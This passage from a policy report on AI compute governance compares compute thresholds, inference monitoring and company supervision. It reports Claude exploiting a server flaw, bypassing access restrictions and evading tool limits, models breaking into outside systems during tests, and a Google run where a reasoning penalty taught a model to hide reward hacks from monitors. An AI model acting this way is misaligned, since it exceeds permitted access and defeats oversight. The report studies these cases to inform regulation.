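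That is less than a millionth of 10^26. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic in under three hours. Adjusting every weight would need several times as much memory, and so more chips, but common methods avoid most of the extra memory by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

No compute threshold could separate harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning, since both can use the same number of chips for the same few hours. Ansari adds that the EU, the UK and the United States all lack an independent technical way to verify that developers have not used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. Regulators must rely on the compute figures developers report.

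A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can still filter its inputs and outputs. These filters are separate from the model, so fine-tuning does not remove them. Someone who runs the model on their own 16 chips can leave them out.

### How more inference raises capability

A finished model often does better when it uses more compute on a task. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, check them and try again before answering, which can multiply the number of tokens they produce. Developers can also run a model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

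1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to check, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't. They help less with designing a pathogen, because somebody would have to test the results in a laboratory, and they don't help at all with a problem the model can never solve.

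Agents add tools and memory to a model. One copy of the model can plan a project while others search for information, write code and check each other's work. Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude agents to extract login data from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with the agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic found no use of its strongest models in these cyber operations, so the criminals did not need them. Some software for organising such attacks is publicly available, and downloading it takes no training compute.

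*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's training-compute threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's voluntary benchmarks do not address inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used much more compute at inference. At those figures, the training run would need about 320 H100s for three months instead of 32,000, and it would fall below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

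The trade is worth more to users with few tasks. A developer pays for training once but for inference on every task, so making 100 attempts at each question would be expensive for a company with millions of customers. An attacker who needs only one working method of breaking into a bank could easily afford 100 attempts.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access is a partial exception. Its limit on computing power covers inference as well as training, but only for customers with owners in certain countries.

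### What monitoring of inference is feasible

Ansari used documentation from four AI vendors to rate 20 ways to govern inference through monitoring, verification or enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These sound much more promising than the hardware tools in Ansari's earlier paper, because on-chip meters are still years away.

The rating means only that the technology exists. A provider may be able to log requests, for instance, without having a system that a regulator could trust. Ansari judged the tools' resistance to attack separately, and the results were weaker. The tools work against users of low or medium ability when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to deceive inspectors. The ratings also cover commercial services, so they provide little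 reassurance about people who run open-weight models at home or in a private data centre.

A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. One of the disputed tools was chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Seven is a small sample, but the disagreements suggest the count of fifteen may be slightly too high.

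Privacy is a bigger obstacle to monitoring inference than to monitoring training. Records of what people ask a chatbot can reveal a great deal about their private lives, far more than a record that a company rented 40,000 chips. Identity checks are also harder for inference. A training customer signs one large contract, but software can send a model millions of small requests on behalf of people the provider never deals with directly.

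### When inference needs a large cluster

Large-scale inference needs a lot of chips, and cloud companies can count those. Suppose that 100 agents each write 10 million tokens a day, using a model with 100 billion active parameters. Together they need:

100 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP a day

Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training. At 10% utilisation, this work would need about 23 H100s, or somewhat more if the agents had to read long documents. A thousand times as many agents would need about 23,000 H100s, which is close to the number that can train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a few months.

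Discussing inference scaling in general, Barnett argues that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses an enormous amount of compute, it may be feasible to run it that way only on large clusters that regulators already monitor. This argument works well for automated AI research, where a company might want 100,000 agents working at once, but poorly for a cyberattack that 100 agents could carry out, since their 23 chips would be hard to notice among those used by ordinary cloud customers.

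A cloud company would also have to work out what the agents were doing. A company's internal research agents might exchange little data with the outside world and run at full capacity all night, so activity on their cluster could look more like training than like running a chatbot. Barnett suggests checking that chips run only approved models, or looking for prohibited kinds of work. Both would require much more access than counting chips and hours does.

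The developer of a closed model usually has that access already. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity by users connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. A cloud company counting operations could not have separated those projects from the rest of Claude's traffic. If the same researchers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, Anthropic would not have known about the projects either.

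## Compute monitoring as a trigger for developer oversight or a replacement for it

A regulator with complete records from every chip maker and cloud provider would still have to decide how to use them. It could control AI development mainly through compute, use the records to choose which developers to examine, or compare the records with what developers report. It could instead supervise large AI companies directly, however much compute they use.

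### Compute as the main control

Barnett's plan relies the most on compute. It would ban training above a compute cap and put large clusters under constant monitoring. Officials would not have to test each model, because Barnett assumes the cap would be low enough to keep every permitted model safe. People could use those models freely. Barnett prefers restricting training to restricting use, because a finished model needs so few chips to run.

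Choosing the cap is the hard part, because it requires knowing what models of a given size can do, and most of that knowledge comes from testing them. Barnett also wants to stop models that could speed up AI research or that someone could modify into something dangerous, and a FLOP count does not reveal either trait. As training became more efficient, the cap would have to come down, so officials would need new test results every year. Compute monitoring could spare them from inspecting every new model, but someone would still have to examine some.

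Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI development would take largely the same monitoring as halting it. For example, a government that wanted every large training run to use a particular safety technique would have to know about every large run. But Barnett accepts that such thorough monitoring may not suit a system based on legal liability, or one based on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks. Most current AI laws rely on that kind of reporting.

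California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI down, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). A compute cap would be one way to do this, though a law could also restrict releases or research.

### Compute as a trigger

Many proposals use compute only to decide which developers need attention. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, whereas they have to plan their compute in advance. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators can also use scaling laws to predict roughly how capable a new model will be and prepare before the developer finishes it.

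Belfield describes how a trigger could lead to stricter oversight. A company would start by notifying the government before a large training run. Later it might have to submit a risk assessment or get approval, much as a nuclear power station's operator has to show that the plant is safe. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports to help them spot undeclared runs. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and regulators could delay its release. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips.

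Suppliers could provide the usage reports and enforce the loss of access. The risk assessment and the tests need the developer's cooperation.

Caputo worried in early 2025 that developers were moving away from ever larger pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and that rules based on it would weaken. Developers have since put more compute into later stages and experiments, which partly confirms this concern. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommend that policymakers be ready to change what the thresholds measure as well as update the numbers.

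### Compute as an independent check

Heim and colleagues present their cloud scheme as a complement to rules for developers. Governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. A cloud provider could help by confirming that a developer had reported every training run above the threshold. The calculation is a subtraction:

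unexplained compute = provider's total − declared training − declared experiments − declared inference

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for a year. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations. The developer declares 2 × 10^26 for training its new model, 5 × 10^26 for experiments and 4 × 10^26 for inference. That leaves 1.6 × 10^26 unexplained, which is enough to train a secret model above the 10^26 threshold.

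But if the chips ran at 35% utilisation, the total would be only 1.1 × 10^27 and there would be no gap. The regulator would need to measure utilisation, or else treat a gap only as a reason to ask questions. Even a perfect match would not prove that the developer had run the safety tests it described.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader check, in which independent auditors would examine a company's compute allocation, models, training processes and internal records, and interview its staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Supplier records might help auditors reach them, because the company under audit doesn't write those records.

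### Supervising the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law might apply to every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies' duties could then extend to small experiments, models that only their own staff use, and how their managers make safety decisions.

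Brundage and colleagues support taking this wider view in audits. A model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and the risk depends partly on the company's security and management. An official who tested only the finished model could miss these problems.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for officials who monitor a company continuously, as some bank supervisors do. They would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and could threaten a deeper investigation if it didn't cooperate. The paper cites a proposal by Wills to let supervisors delay a model's deployment, order changes to it or reverse it.

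Another version would leave much of the daily work to a self-regulatory organisation. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, and could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body. Critics fear that the industry would capture it or that its rules would stifle development.

A spending threshold could also miss some developers, such as a young company or one that built a capable model cheaply by distilling a larger one. Foreign companies may not disclose what they spend, and many private American companies don't. A spending threshold would pick out many of the same companies as a compute threshold, because compute is a large part of a frontier developer's costs. The main difference is that officials could look at everything the company does instead of waiting for one model to exceed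 a compute threshold.

### What current laws require

The main laws in force or about to take effect all use a compute threshold, and two of them add a test of company size.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No minimum | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
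| Position in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who works out the compute | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Does the law require suppliers to verify it? | No | No | No |

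Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a general-purpose model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers of models that were on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, for reasons such as its abilities or number of users, so the Act doesn't depend entirely on compute.

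As Ansari pointed out, regulators have to rely on developers' own compute figures. The Commission's guidelines also allow an error of 30% in a developer's estimate. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The AI Office can demand documents, so it could presumably ask the developer for its cloud bills, but the Act does not require the cloud provider to report anything.

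California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead puts its duties on developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in a model's compute total, which partly answers Caputo's concern about pretraining.

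The revenue test in California and New York brings those laws closer to company-based regulation. A startup that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue is exempt from the main duties, even though its model may be as dangerous as one from an established company. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

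The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The center wants Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities. Erben and co-authors, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. That would reduce the AI Office's caseload now, but it would exempt models trained with up to ten times the compute of the current threshold.

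California may soon require more of developers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Moses describes the state's existing audit laws as much weaker. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and another requires auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. A federal task force is targeting California's AI laws, so some of these requirements may not survive.

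ARI, an advocacy group, complains that no law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate for the risks. It says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. If so, the federal government already has considerable power over developers, but nobody outside it can tell what standards a model must meet.

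### Which questions each company can answer

Regulators need several kinds of information about a frontier model, and suppliers can provide only some of it.

| Question | Chip designers and factories | Cloud providers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training? | They know the first buyer, who may not be the developer | They know the direct customer and can check its owners | They know what they are training and for whom |
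| How much compute did the model take? | They can limit the possible total from chip sales | They can measure a customer's total and sometimes estimate single runs | They can give a figure for each model |
| What can the model do? | They don't know | They don't know, beyond a rough guess from its compute | They can test it, but may miss abilities |
| How did the developer test it? | They don't know | They don't normally know | They have the methods and results |
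| How secure are the weights? | They know the chips' security features | They know about their buildings and networks | They know which staff and software can reach the weights |
| What went wrong in use? | They don't know | They may know about attacks on their servers, or abuse of models they host | They have records of use on their own services, but not of copies others run |

Suppliers are most useful for answering questions about identity and compute. To assess the security of a model's weights, a regulator would need information from both the developer and its cloud provider, because guarding a data center does little to protect the weights if an employee can copy them from a laptop.

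The developer's own answers may be wrong or incomplete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes outside testing for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks, and considers whether the model might recognise a test or deliberately underperform. It also concludes that Google's AI does not yet greatly accelerate AI research from start to finish, though it is automating parts of the work. That conclusion bears directly on the danger Barnett wants to prevent. To reach it, Google had to know how its researchers used the model, which cloud billing records don't show.

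### Anthropic's unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

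Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact. It informed the White House and each agency, but did not publicly name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

A compute trigger would have pointed officials to Anthropic long before, since the company was already one of the world's largest users of compute, but the trigger would not have led them to the form. If Claude wrote 100,000 tokens while working on such a task, and the model used 100 billion parameters per token, the job would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. One H100 running at 10% utilisation could do that in just over three minutes. A cloud provider might have recorded a connection to a government website, but the connection would look like an ordinary visit.

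Finding such behaviour is hard even with access to the model's logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, covers four more serious cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests. The company found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another set of transcripts, and found the fourth case, which happened in January, in August while preparing material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

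Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. No regulator could read that many transcripts by hand, but an auditor could check which records the company searched and ask for the missing ones. Anthropic had already found one gap while preparing to share data with METR.

These disclosures may have gone further than the law required. California defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the October cases probably did not have to be reported. Under company-based supervision, officials could also ask about smaller incidents before one caused serious harm.

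### Google's misapplied penalty

Four days later, Google described a different kind of problem. Models sometimes learn to "reward hack", or get a good score without doing the task properly. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for hacking to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report.

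Over the course of training, the model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it did not mention in its reasoning went from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of hacking accurately track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty had trained the model to stop mentioning its hacks. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

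The mistake could matter a great deal in a larger model, because people who monitor its reasoning would see fewer warnings just as its behaviour got worse. Chip and power records would not reveal the mistake, since the same chips could run for the same number of hours and exchange similar amounts of data with or without the penalty. Google also mainly uses its own chips and data centres, so no outside provider would have records of the run.

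A trigger based on individual training runs would have missed this run anyway. Google called it small and said it was not part of any production model. A company-based law could cover it, but officials would learn about it only if Google told them or an auditor examined the company's training methods.

### Missed developers and needless alarms

A compute trigger can miss a dangerous developer or flag a harmless one. Epoch AI's 2025 list of twelve organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP may illustrate both errors. It left out Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, which Bommasani and colleagues named as examples of frontier developers. Seven of the twelve listed organisations, including Mistral, Nvidia and the oil company Aramco, were not among those examples.

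Bommasani and colleagues did not try to name every frontier developer, so those seven are not all false alarms. The three omissions may have been above the threshold, because Epoch AI could not estimate every model's compute.

The regulator could lower the threshold to miss fewer developers. At the end of 2025, the chips that the five leading developers weren't using could have supported at most 99 month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or 990 runs of 10^25. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a different customer used each block of chips all year, and that an official needed two weeks to investigate each customer. At 50 working weeks a year, the higher threshold would require about four officials and the lower one about 40, a difference of 36, which is the number of people in the EU's whole evaluation unit.

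Most of these customers would have no worrying model. The inquiries would also take up their time, and some might object to revealing business plans. But two weeks is a small burden compared with overlooking a model that could help someone make a weapon. The lower threshold makes sense if screening is quick and confidential, but much less sense if every flag leads to a full investigation.

Some developers that compute monitoring misses soon reveal themselves by releasing their models. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published capable models, which a regulator can download and test without knowing how much compute they took to train. These tests come too late to prevent the release of the weights, but officials can still use the results to decide which developer to examine next. A company that keeps a model for its own use is harder to find. A regulator might learn about it from a supplier, a whistleblower,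 unusual hiring or someone outside the company whom the model has harmed.

Using more than one trigger would therefore be sensible. A developer could come under scrutiny because of its total compute, its spending, its models' test results or a serious incident. EU rules already allow some of this. More triggers would also produce more false alarms, so officials would need a quick way to release developers that turned out not to need scrutiny.

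### How much staff time each design saves

There do not appear to be published staffing estimates for the four designs, but a simple example can show where savings might come from. Suppose that full supervision of one developer takes three officials, collecting and checking a supplier's records takes half an official, and investigating a flagged customer takes two weeks. The total is:

officials = 3 × developers supervised + 0.5 × suppliers + 0.04 × flagged customers

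In this example, the regulator watches 25 suppliers. If there are 15 developers, 10 need full supervision and supplier records flag 25 customers. If there are 60 developers, 12 need full supervision and the records flag 100 customers. Using compute as the main control would require closer monitoring, so the example allows two officials per supplier in that case.

| Design | Officials with 15 developers | Officials with 60 developers |
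|---|---|---|
| Full supervision of every developer, without supplier data | 45 | 180 |
| Compute as the main control | 51 | 54 |
| Compute as a trigger | 44 | 53 |
| Full supervision of every developer, with supplier data as a check | 58 | 193 |
| Supervision of large companies only | 30 | 36 |

The trigger saves almost no staff with 15 developers, but more than two thirds with 60. The saving with 60 depends on the threshold rising with the size of training runs, which keeps the number of developers under full supervision nearly constant. If the threshold stayed fixed and all 60 developers crossed it, the trigger would require about 197 officials, more than supervising everyone without supplier data.

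Using compute as the main control also keeps staffing steady as the number of developers grows, but the 54 officials under this approach would not test models or investigate incidents, so the government would need other people for that work. Using supplier data as a check adds staff in this example, though it might save some time if officials no longer had to reconstruct developers' compute figures.

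Supervising only large companies takes the fewest people. Both this design and the trigger save staff mostly by exempting smaller developers, which a law can do by requiring developers to declare their own compute or spending. Using supplier records requires about 17 extra officials in the 60-developer example. Those officials would find little if every developer were honest, and they could instead supervise five more developers.

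Supplier monitoring is worth the cost if it finds developers that would otherwise stay hidden or deters companies from hiding. It would cost more if the number of cloud providers grew. The upper estimate for the end of 2026 is 320 owners of large clusters, and monitoring them would take 160 officials if each owner required half of one official's time.

Private auditors could reduce the government's workload more directly by doing much of the examination themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to hold these auditors to account, so the government would not have to repeat every audit. But audit firms would need the same few specialists as the regulator. Hiring them away from the regulator would lower the government's payroll without increasing the number of people able to examine a frontier model.
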